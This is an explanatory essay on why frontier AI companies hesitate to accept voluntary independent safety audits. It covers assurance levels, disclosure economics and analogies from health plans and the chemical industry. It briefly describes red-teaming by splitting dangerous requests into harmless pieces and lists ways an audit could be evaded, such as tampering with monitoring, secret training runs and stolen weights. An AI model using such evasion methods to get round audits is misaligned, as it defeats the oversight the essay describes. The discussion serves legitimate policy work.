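# Getting AI companies to accept independent safety audits before the law requires them

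## What an independent safety audit is, and what a company agrees to

In a safety audit of an AI company, outsiders with access to non-public information judge whether the company's statements about safety are true and whether its practices meet stated criteria. Accountants have audited listed companies on similar terms for generations. In AI the practice is new and has depended mostly on the companies' goodwill. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that the companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts.

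Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of such a company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Up to the end of 2025, most outside testers had only the same access as ordinary users, so their work did not meet this condition. "External review" is a broader term for any outside examination, from reading a single risk report to a full audit.

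### One claim, examined in different ways

Imagine a company, Tarnbrook, that releases a new model and announces: "Our model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen."

Most readers would first see the evidence in Tarnbrook's own risk report. In it, the company's staff describe the tests they ran, list the safeguards and argue that the claim follows from them. They know the model better than anyone outside the company, but they work for a company with a launch date and they decide which results to publish.

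An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A laboratory might ask the model several hundred questions about growing and handling viruses and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. The score describes one version of the model under one set of conditions. In red-teaming, testers try to get forbidden help out of the model, for instance by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. A single success refutes Tarnbrook's claim that the model cannot give such help, but a failure shows only that these testers found no way to get it in the time they had.

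A certification is a statement by an outside body that a company or product meets a published standard. If the standard requires a filter on biological questions and a retest every quarter but sets no pass mark, Tarnbrook could honestly earn its certificate with a filter that misses half of the dangerous requests. Certifications already exist for AI products. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering that pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's controls over data, with AIUC-1, a certification that involves technical testing of AI agents.

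An auditor would first have to establish what Tarnbrook's claim means by "amateur" and how much assistance would count as helping one. The auditor would then ask for the results Tarnbrook left out of its report, rerun some of the tests, try the model with its safeguards off and check that the tested version is the one on sale. The staff who approved the launch would have to explain what they knew at the time. Evaluations and red-teaming supply part of the evidence, but the auditor must also reach a conclusion and state how much confidence it deserves.

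Tests of the model on sale can miss other risks. Tarnbrook may guard its public chatbot well but run an unfiltered copy for its own researchers. An engineer may loosen a filter the week after the test. Thieves may copy the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run the model with no filter at all. In each case the tests of the chatbot were accurate, but people were wrong to feel reassured by them. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole. Avoiding this error is their main reason for auditing the company and not just its models. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discuss this shift in *Scaling Laws*.

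### The parties, and what independence means

An audit involves the company, the auditor and the people who rely on the result: customers, insurers, investors, officials and the public. The people who rely on the result rarely see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. Every version should state what the auditor examined, what fell outside the scope and why.

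A company that consents to an audit therefore agrees to much more than giving testers access to an interface. It agrees to hand over internal documents and make its staff available for interviews. It lets the auditor choose the methods and widen the inquiry if something turns up. It also accepts that outsiders will read the auditor's conclusion. Under the proposal, the company may correct factual errors and record its objections, but the auditor decides the conclusion.

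An independent auditor has nothing to gain or lose from what it finds. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and the fee should not depend on the result. No single client should supply a material part of the auditor's income. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, though Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a limit can work in a field with so few clients. Anyone who moves between the auditor and the company should first wait out a cooling-off period. A company's internal audit department does not qualify as independent, however much freedom it has from the product teams.

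Desai adds a case that these rules need to cover. A firm helps a developer design its safety controls, later tests them within a narrow scope, and issues a favourable report that customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs an assessment firm and so has a commercial interest in strict qualifications for assessors, but the example is valid regardless of who offers it.

Payment is the weak point, because the company usually chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Even an auditor on a fixed fee may suspect that the next contract, or continued access, depends on favorable findings. Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts proved fraudulent, are the standard warnings from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues called for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. Many of the people who understand frontier models best also have a conflict of interest, because they hold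 shares in the companies that build them. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would keep such people out of the lead role but let them work on a narrow technical question if they disclose what they own.

Much of this thinking comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Brundage co-founded after leaving OpenAI in October 2024 and launched publicly in January 2026. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI is a think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become an industry auditor. It expects accounting firms, testing firms and start-ups to do that work. Its staff helped write AEF-1, a first standard for how outside evaluators should work, which includes a duty to disclose conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and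 wants a more demanding one.

AVERI also has ties to the AI industry. Kahn reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. One donor is the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI products and would benefit from wider auditing. Others are current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives. Five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models. Brundage discloses all this and notes that no donor provides a majority of the funding. Still, AVERI describes itself as a research institute while also working to increase demand for the audits it studies.

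### Why publishing documents is not enough

Tarnbrook needs an auditor because it cannot publish everything. To prove its claim publicly, it would have to print the dangerous questions it asked, the answers it got and how its filters work, which would give useful instructions to the amateur it has in mind. Companies already withhold details of how they think someone might use their models to make biological weapons. Other facts are trade secrets or concern models that the company runs only internally.

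Publication also lets the company choose what to disclose. If Tarnbrook ran ten tests and published seven, readers would not learn about the other three from the document. Most readers could not interpret the raw logs even if they received them.

An auditor avoids this problem by reading the confidential material and publishing a judgement on it. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor is competent and independent. Published documents are still useful because they contain claims that an auditor can test.

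The industry describes a smaller role for outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that frontier AI companies set up, presents third-party assessments as a way to confirm or supplement the companies' internal assessments "where appropriate", which keeps the company's own assessment central. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, not just check an approach the company has already chosen. Much of the bargaining over a first audit is about which of these roles the auditor will have.

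### The four assurance levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about Tarnbrook on very different evidence. An assurance level indicates how much confidence the conclusion deserves, given the auditor's access and how far the auditor relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

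| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled testing brings out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
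| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Carelessness; selective use of favourable results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, with weights and training data; any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
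| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

For Tarnbrook, an AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an interface produced no sign that the model gives an amateur meaningful help. An AAL-2 auditor could add that Tarnbrook's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that managers followed the company's release rules for this launch. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, whereas an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. Neither could promise to catch a company that set out to deceive. AAL-3 closes most of that gap. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it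 can, and is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

A level measures confidence in an audit's conclusions, not safety, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. Findings at any level can become misleading within days or weeks because companies constantly change their models and filters. Under the proposal, every report would list the conditions its finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

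They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought the methods for AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and those for AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Only AAL-1 had been tried. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among its first examples; METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. They concede that some other professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. A company that announces "an independent audit" without naming a level may therefore mean what an accountant would call a limited review.

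The scheme is still a proposal. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that test models or certify products and could gain business from it, and no official body yet checks whether an auditor who claims AAL-2 has done the required work. Readers can still use the table's questions about access and time to assess any audit report, whatever its label.

### What "voluntary" covers

An audit is voluntary when no law compels the company to undergo it, but the company may still be under pressure to agree. The pressure is lowest when a company invites an auditor in before anyone has asked. It is higher when a large customer or an insurer makes an audit a condition of doing business, because refusing would mean losing the customer or the insurance. It is highest when a company promises an audit to a government that might otherwise legislate, or does so under pressure from an angry public.

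Promises made under political pressure tend to be broad. When AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, O'Brien and Miller noted that some of these called for outside oversight without detailing who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026, after a run of security incidents, names outside auditors, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it in many ways as a path to self-regulation. An audit that a company accepts under pressure can still be useful. A reluctant company that grants AAL-2 access gives the public more than a willing one that only lets auditors use an interface for a week.

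As of early December 2026, Illinois has enacted a law that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* calls these audits the first of their kind, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. Under the White House accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). It also does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. The companies' deadline for minimum internal standards on their technical safety controls is 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline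 for hiring auditors.

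## Why the first company hesitates

A competent auditor has offered to audit Tarnbrook. No law requires the directors to accept, and none of the company's rivals has accepted such an offer. The directors have to weigh what they would gain from an audit against what it might cost. Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, help show which parts of that decision matter most.

### The decision as a sum

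Suppose Tarnbrook would gain 40 in trust by being the first company audited, mostly from customers and officials who now doubt all AI companies. The audit would cost 10, including the fee, staff time and any launch delay. Tarnbrook's safety staff put the chance of a seriously bad finding at 0.3. Such a finding would do 150 of damage, because Tarnbrook would be the only company in the news with a documented fault. The expected loss from a bad finding is therefore 0.3 × 150 = 45. The expected net gain is 40 − 10 − 45 = −15, so the directors decline.

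Now suppose that Tarnbrook's rivals already have auditors. An audit no longer sets Tarnbrook apart, so the gain in trust is only 10. A bad finding does 50 in damage, since readers can compare it with faults found at other companies. But refusing would now look suspicious and cost Tarnbrook 20 in lost business. Avoiding that loss counts in favour of the audit, so the total becomes 10 − 10 − 15 + 20 = +5, and the directors accept.

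Tarnbrook is equally safe in both cases, and only its rivals' behaviour differs. This is the early-adopter problem. The first company to undergo an audit bears costs and exposure that its unaudited rivals avoid, so each waits for another to start. Some of what the first company spends also helps those who wait. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) describes a seller who must first teach customers what "quality" means, at its own expense, while its competitors share the benefit. The first AI company to be audited would also have to work out with its auditor what a sound audit looks like, and later companies could copy the result.

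Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Jin borrows an example from Milgrom and Roberts in which a cigarette maker keeps quiet about addiction, even though its brand is less addictive than others, because the news would put people off all cigarettes. Similarly, Tarnbrook might prove that its model gives a would-be poisoner less help than any rival's, but readers might mainly remember that all such models give some help.

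On these figures, the situation is stable when no company has an auditor, because a company that gets one alone loses 15. It is also stable when every company has one, since dropping out alone leaves a company 5 worse off. An industry could therefore go unaudited for years even though each company would accept an audit if the others had.

The companies would still all be better off if none of them had an auditor. If that situation counts as zero, each company stands at 10 − 10 − 15 = −15 once they all have auditors, and a lone refuser would stand at −20, so each would rather be audited than be the last holdout. This calculation leaves out what the public gains and any new customers who would buy AI services only from an audited industry. Unless those customers are worth more than 15 to each company, the companies share an interest in nobody going first.

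The chance of a bad finding is a bigger obstacle than the price of the audit. If a donor paid the whole cost, the first company's total would rise only from −15 to −5. Going first is worthwhile if the chance of a bad finding is below 0.2, and following is worthwhile if it is below 0.4. A company that puts its own chance between 0.2 and 0.4 will refuse to lead but agree to follow, and such differences between companies matter later for getting the others to join.

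### Changing the terms

The contract can also change the sum. If the auditor must show Tarnbrook its findings and give it time to fix faults before publication, the report can describe a fault together with its repair, and the damage falls from 150 to 80. The contract could instead let Tarnbrook veto publication altogether.

| | Going first | Going after rivals | Going first, with time to correct errors | Going first, with a veto |
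|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in trust | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Cost of the audit | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Expected damage | −45 (0.3 × 150) | −15 (0.3 × 50) | −24 (0.3 × 80) | 0 |
| Penalty for silence avoided | 0 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −15 | +5 | +6 | 0 |

Having time to correct errors makes going first barely worthwhile. If readers suspect that the company used those weeks to soften the report, and the gain in trust drops below 34, going first is no longer worthwhile.

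A veto over publication protects Tarnbrook from a damaging report but also removes most of the benefit of a good one, because readers know that they would never see a bad report and that a good one may be missing its worst pages. Tarnbrook then has little reason to accept or refuse an audit, and the public learns little either way. Much of the bargaining over publication in a first contract is about options between these two arrangements.

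### Why economists expected silence to break down

A well-known argument in economics implies that companies with something good to show should not hesitate for long. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), independently explained why a seller who can prove quality at no cost will do so. Customers first assume that a silent seller is average, so every seller above the average gains by proving its quality. Customers then lower their estimate of the sellers who are still silent, and the best of those gain by proving their quality in turn. Economists call this process unravelling.

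In a simple example, five AI companies range in quality from 1 to 5. Customers pay an audited company a price equal to its known quality, and pay each unaudited company the average quality of the unaudited group.

| Companies without an audit | What customers pay each of them | Best company in the group | What it gains by proving its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
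| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If audits are free, companies 5, 4, 3 and 2 accept in turn. Company 1 has nothing to gain by accepting, but customers can identify it anyway because it is the only one that hasn't accepted.

If an audit costs 1.2, the process stops after two steps. Company 5 gets audited because it gains 2, which is more than the audit costs. Company 4 would not have gone first, because it would have ended up with 2.8 after paying for the audit, compared with 3 if it stayed silent. Once company 5 has left the group, a silent company gets only 2.5, so company 4 gets audited too. Company 3 would gain only 1, which is less than the audit costs, so it stays out and customers continue to treat it as no better than a 2.

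Milgrom's model is more general. A salesman knows several facts about a product and may report or conceal any of them, but he cannot lie. Because he could always report everything, he will conceal facts only if the buyer's opinion ends up at least as high as the full facts would make it. But the buyer's opinion is right on average, so if it is never too low, it can never be too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealment. The buyer assumes that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

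For this to work, the buyer must be able to tell that something is missing. Milgrom points out that in the model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An AI company's customers cannot do that, and its auditors cannot yet do it fully. Brundage and colleagues treat completeness as one of the main technical problems in reaching the two highest assurance levels. An employee can switch off a safety feature or carry an AI model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and outsiders may never find out.

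Milgrom also looked at a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, up to that limit. Someone with an hour to read a long risk report is in much the same position. An auditor with three months can take in far more, which is a reason to want an audit even when everything a company publishes is true.

### When proof is expensive

The five-company example with a price of 1.2 is a small version of a result that Verrecchia published in 1983. As *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises it, when disclosure has a fixed cost, only companies above some threshold of quality disclose, and the threshold rises with the cost. In the table, a price of 1.6 would keep company 4 silent, and a price of 2 would leave company 5 with no reason to disclose either. A silent company may therefore be a bad one, or a decent one for which proof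 costs too much.

The auditor's fee is probably a smaller burden for a frontier AI company than the disclosure an audit requires. The company must let outsiders see its training methods and unreleased models, and may have to describe a weakness that criminals could use before anyone has fixed it. Some of this burden shrinks with time. In slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu notes that information may become less commercially sensitive, which lowers the threshold for disclosing it. A secret training method, for example, may be common knowledge a year later. A company that refuses immediate publication might therefore agree to publication after a delay, although by then the findings may describe a model it no longer sells.

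Richarson also reports Verrecchia's later finding that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it hurts the company more. A thorough audit yields more precise information than a brief one, so by this argument a higher assurance level should draw in more companies, but it also costs more. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce the cost of audits but not eliminate it. They warn that if only some companies take part, responsible developers could pay for audits while the public remains exposed to the companies that don't.

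### When a company does not know how safe it is

Company 5 in the example knows that it is a 5, but Tarnbrook's directors have only their staff's estimate of 0.3. Much of their hesitation comes from that uncertainty.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot be sure the manager has the information. Because a silent manager may not have it, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be taken for an uninformed one.

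In a hypothetical market of ten AI companies, there are two at each quality from 1 to 5, and only one of each pair has tested itself thoroughly. Tested companies can prove their quality at no cost. Those of quality 3, 4 and 5 publish their results, while those of quality 1 and 2 keep quiet. The five untested companies, whose average quality is 3, have nothing to publish. Customers cannot tell the seven silent companies apart, so they value each at the group's average quality, which is 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6. Unravelling stops because the tested company of quality 2 does better by keeping quiet than by publishing.

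In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) model a share market with both reasons for silence. If investors know that the manager is informed but disclosure is costly, the company's shares trade at a discount to its expected cash flows. If investors are unsure whether the manager is informed, the shares can trade at a premium. A company can therefore gain financially from looking uninformed, which may make it less willing to seek information.

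Such ignorance is plausible in AI. Brundage and colleagues list developers' limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems among the main weaknesses of internal testing. They also report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. An auditor might well tell Tarnbrook something its own staff do not know. That possibility is one of the best reasons for the public to want an audit, but Tarnbrook counts it as the expected loss of 45.

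A confidential trial audit could reduce that loss. Suppose Tarnbrook pays for one, fixes the problems it finds, and lowers the chance of a bad finding in the real audit from 0.3 to 0.15. Going first would then be worth 40 − 10 − 22.5 = +7.5, before subtracting the cost of the trial. But if the trial goes badly, Tarnbrook can cancel the real audit and look like any other company that hasn't been audited.

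### How people read silence

Unravelling also requires readers to treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in an experimental game. A sender decided whether to share private information with a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing, at least until they had repeated feedback. When asked, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. They withheld bad news because they expected receivers to judge them too kindly.

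The five-company example changes if customers are credulous and keep valuing every silent company at 3, whatever the others have disclosed. Only companies 4 and 5 then gain from a free audit, and only company 5 gains if the audit costs 1.2.

Receivers in the experiment did better with feedback, and people who rely on AI companies get very little of it. They seldom learn later what a silent company was hiding. Jin notes that the basic theory assumes every customer knows disclosure is possible, but many of these people do not know that the company could have asked for an audit. A column on VoxEU, a website for economists, concludes that "policymakers should help customers to understand the sound of silence". A public list of frontier AI companies, with the date and assurance level of each one's last audit, would be a cheap way to do that, because blank entries would be easy to notice.

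Two food studies that Jin reviews suggest this could matter. Mathios studied salad dressings sold before a 1990 law on nutrition labels. The makers who labelled voluntarily all had relatively healthy products, but many other makers printed no label. In Los Angeles County, inspectors gave restaurants hygiene grade cards, which only some municipalities required them to display. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene improved substantially whether or not display was required, with little practical difference between the two. A likely reason is that diners knew inspected restaurants had grades, so they could guess that a restaurant with no card on display had a poor one.

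### When the harm falls on other people

All these models treat quality as something the buyer pays for, but many of the worst dangers of frontier AI fall on people other than the buyer. A software firm that licenses Tarnbrook's model wants it to write sound code. If a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen, the victims may never have dealt with Tarnbrook or any of its customers.

Suppose customers count only a quarter of each point of safety when they decide what to pay. Company 5's gain from proving its quality then shrinks from 2 to 0.5, below the audit's price of 1.2, and no company seeks an audit. Even the safest company would seek one only if customers counted more than 60 percent of each point.

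Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why market pressure may not be enough and a legal duty may be needed. One is that prices do not reflect harm to outsiders. Another is that some developers do not make business customers a priority, and some, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., put little weight on releasing products at all, so few buyers could penalise their silence. Customers may also have less influence in an industry where profits could be years away. Finally, an accident at the least careful company can discredit the rest, so a careful company that pays for an audit still shares the blame for its rivals' failures.

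### What American health plans did

American health insurers have had to decide whether to volunteer for accreditation. In the early 1990s, health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which are insurers that pay mainly for care from their own network of doctors, had a poor reputation for quality. Two of the industry's trade associations had founded the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) in 1979. It claimed independence in 1990, with money from a foundation and matching funds from the health plans, and began accrediting plans in 1991.

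Jin followed the results to 1998. The committee sent physicians and other experts to examine each applicant, then granted accreditation for three years, for one year or provisionally, or refused it. It published every decision, including refusals, free of charge, so a plan that applied could not block publication. The fee was $10,000, but preparing for the review cost another $20,000 to $90,000. Tarnbrook should likewise expect its own staff's work to cost more than the auditor's.

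In 1991, 16 of 568 HMOs held accreditation or were applying for it. By 1995 the figure was 193 of 562. Growth then slowed, and in 1998 it was 235 of 647, or 36 percent. These HMOs served 69 percent of all HMO members, so voluntary accreditation reached most patients even though most HMOs didn't take part. In frontier AI that would be a mixed result, because a company with few customers can still build a dangerous model.

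The plans that applied averaged about 174,000 members, compared with 90,000 across all plans. They were also older and more often belonged to national chains. Size plausibly mattered because a large plan can spread a fixed cost over more members. Applicants also tended to serve richer areas with more elderly people and more health risks, where patients presumably cared more about quality.

In separate work on HMOs, *Competition and health plan performance* (Scanlon, Swaminathan, Chernew and colleagues, 2005) found that plans which made their performance data public did significantly better than plans which did not, so customers who suspected the silent plans of lower quality were right on average. But plans also had other motives for silence. Jung's *Incentives for voluntary disclosure of quality information in HMO markets* found unravelling to be important but incomplete, and examined one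 motive that the basic theory leaves out, which is that a plan with a reputation for good care may attract the sickest and most expensive members. An AI company that proved its safeguards worked might likewise attract hospitals and armed forces, whose accidents would be the most expensive, though it could charge them more.

With each additional rival, a plan was about 10 percent less likely to apply for accreditation at any given time, a pattern the simple theory does not predict. Counties with more plans were more likely to have at least one applicant and had their first one sooner, but their plans were less likely to all apply. Jin concludes that plans used accreditation to stand out from their competitors. This is evidence against the argument about paying to educate customers, which implies that the first applicants should appear where competition is weakest. She cautions that her results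 are correlations and do not prove that competition caused the pattern.

Her findings also cast doubt on the part of Tarnbrook's calculation in which audits at rival companies make an audit more attractive. This is true only if readers penalize companies heavily enough for staying silent. With a penalty of 5 instead of 20, the follower's total is 10 − 10 − 15 + 5 = −10. If the first company had time to correct errors, it would accept an audit for a gain of 6, and its rivals would refuse one. Crowded health insurance markets showed a somewhat similar pattern.

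In 1998 the average county had five or six plans, about as many as the White House accord has companies. Populous counties had more, and the typical plan faced about ten rivals. Jin found that plans with very few rivals had a weak tendency to make the same choice as their competitors, while plans with more rivals tended to choose differently. Her estimates are imprecise for plans with few rivals, but they put the change somewhere between one rival and about four. Each company in the accord has at least five rivals. If the comparison holds, persuading one company to go first will not be enough to bring in the rest.

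### Moving together

A joint promise such as the White House accord can get round the early-adopter problem, because no company has to move alone. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that an external auditor is to assess whether each company's internal controls work, and a committee of the company's board is to evaluate the auditor's reports. Stan reports that the deadlines came out of a later meeting between the companies and a White House task force. Each company that hires an auditor is now much closer to being a follower than a pioneer.

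The hesitation may just move from hiring auditors to publishing their reports. The audits still have no finishing date, and a board committee can read a report without anyone outside learning what is in it. The first company to release a serious finding would still be alone in the news and would risk 150 of damage instead of 50.

By January, readers should know which companies have auditors. A company that has had one for a year will find it hard to claim it doesn't know its own risks, but it can still say for a long time that the work is unfinished. If the six companies agreed on one date for publishing summaries, none would have to go first, and a missing summary would be as noticeable as a missing grade card in a Los Angeles restaurant.

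## What a company's reputation gains and risks

In the Tarnbrook directors' calculation, the main benefit of going first was a gain of 40 in trust, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. An audit adds to trust only if people learn something from it about Tarnbrook that they could not learn from its advertising.

### What makes an audit believable

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action, which he called a signal, can reveal something that people cannot observe directly. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* gives his main condition, which is that the net benefit of sending the signal must differ between types of sender. A long warranty is a good signal because it costs the maker of bad refrigerators more than the maker of good ones.

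Paying the auditor's fee doesn't show that a company is careful, because careless companies pay the same fee. But the auditor is more likely to find something serious at a careless company. This example assumes that chance is 0.1 at a careful company and 0.6 at a careless one, and keeps the other figures from Tarnbrook's calculation. A shallower audit in this example costs the same but catches only one serious fault in six.

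| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough audit | 40 − 10 − (0.1 × 150) = +15 | 40 − 10 − (0.6 × 150) = −60 |
| Shallow audit | 40 − 10 − 2.5 = +27.5 | 40 − 10 − 15 = +15 |

Only the careful company volunteers for the thorough audit, so customers can infer that a company that volunteers for it is careful. Careless companies also volunteer for the shallow audit. Once customers notice that careless companies hold the same report, they stop giving credit for it and the gain of 40 disappears. Letting companies veto publication has a similar effect, because a careless company can then apply without fear that a bad report will be published.

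*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King's 2008 study of the chemical industry, applies Spence's reasoning to voluntary schemes. For membership to signal good performance, joining must be too burdensome for poor performers but worthwhile for good ones. Someone credible, usually a third-party auditor, must check that members follow the rules, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual companies.

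The audience has to understand the signal too. If newspapers ignore assurance levels, a company can get the same headline from an AAL-1 audit as from an AAL-2 audit, with much less exposure. The result must also be specific to one company, because news that six companies have hired auditors gives nobody a reason to prefer Tarnbrook to the other five.

### Giving critics something to quote

Suppose the auditor finds twelve faults at Tarnbrook, and Tarnbrook fixes ten before publication. A rival has forty faults that nobody has looked for. A journalist writing about AI safety can report twelve faults at Tarnbrook and none at the rival. A careful reader would guess that the rival is no better, but Jin and colleagues found in an experiment that many people do not make that kind of guess.

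Critics also tend to choose prominent targets. Barnett and King mention the protests against Starbucks and Nike over working conditions at their suppliers. Those conditions were no worse than at rivals' suppliers, and sometimes better. A company that advertises its first audit makes itself more prominent and gives its critics a standard to hold it to.

The effect weakens when whoever judges the companies marks them down for silence, because an examined company then at least gets credit for what it discloses. Two attempts to grade AI companies, described below, work this way.

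### Sharing a reputation with rivals

A company with a spotless report can still suffer for what its rivals do. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the first chairman of the American industry's safety institute concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." To measure this effect, Barnett and King examined 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over five days and compared them with the prices those shares would normally have reached. Their sample included 735 companies.

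In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Afterwards, investors came to treat an accident at one company as news about others in the same line of business. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the other companies' share prices by about 0.3 percent. After Bhopal, it cut them by about 1.1 percent. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4 percent on average over the whole period.

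The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members opened plants to visitors, told neighbours about hazards and helped each other in emergencies. From 1990, an accident at one company caused negligible losses at others. Barnett and King found no evidence that this was because people had forgotten Bhopal. The losses fell because accidents at member companies now did less harm to other companies. Members gained no extra protection from accidents at other companies.

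Responsible Care had no outside auditor in this period, and earlier research that Barnett and King cite found that members did not cut pollution any faster than non-members. So a voluntary programme can repair an industry's reputation without making it cleaner. For AI, that is a reason to check what auditors were allowed to examine before trusting a joint scheme.

Shared reputation also explains why a careful company may want its rivals audited. Suppose each of Tarnbrook's five rivals has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious accident this year, and each accident would lose Tarnbrook 60 units of trust. Its expected loss is 5 × 0.05 × 60 = 15 units. If audits halved those chances, Tarnbrook's expected loss would fall to 7.5 units, even if no auditor visited Tarnbrook.

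Every rival can make the same calculation about Tarnbrook, so each would like the others to go through the trouble. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this free riding among the main difficulties of industry schemes. Some companies take part anyway. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data on chemical companies to examine why they took part. The evidence suggested that they were motivated more by a wish to maintain something that benefited the whole industry than by any advantage reserved for members.

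A leading AI company that asks for its rivals to be audited may also hope to burden them with costs it can bear more easily. Officials should expect both motives and judge the proposed audit by what it would require.

### The promises of 2023

AI companies have now made enough public promises to allow a rough test of how much concern for their reputation leads them to keep their word. In 2023, 15 companies made the first large set of promises, eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments covered areas including red-teaming, security, public reporting and research, and set no penalty for breaking them.

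For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3 percent, though the abstract gives it as 54. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. The average for that area is 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 in the results section, but only the lower figure matches the individual scores.

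The companies did almost as badly on their promise to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties. They averaged 34.4 percent, and eight scored zero. Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty programme without stating that the programme covered its AI systems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

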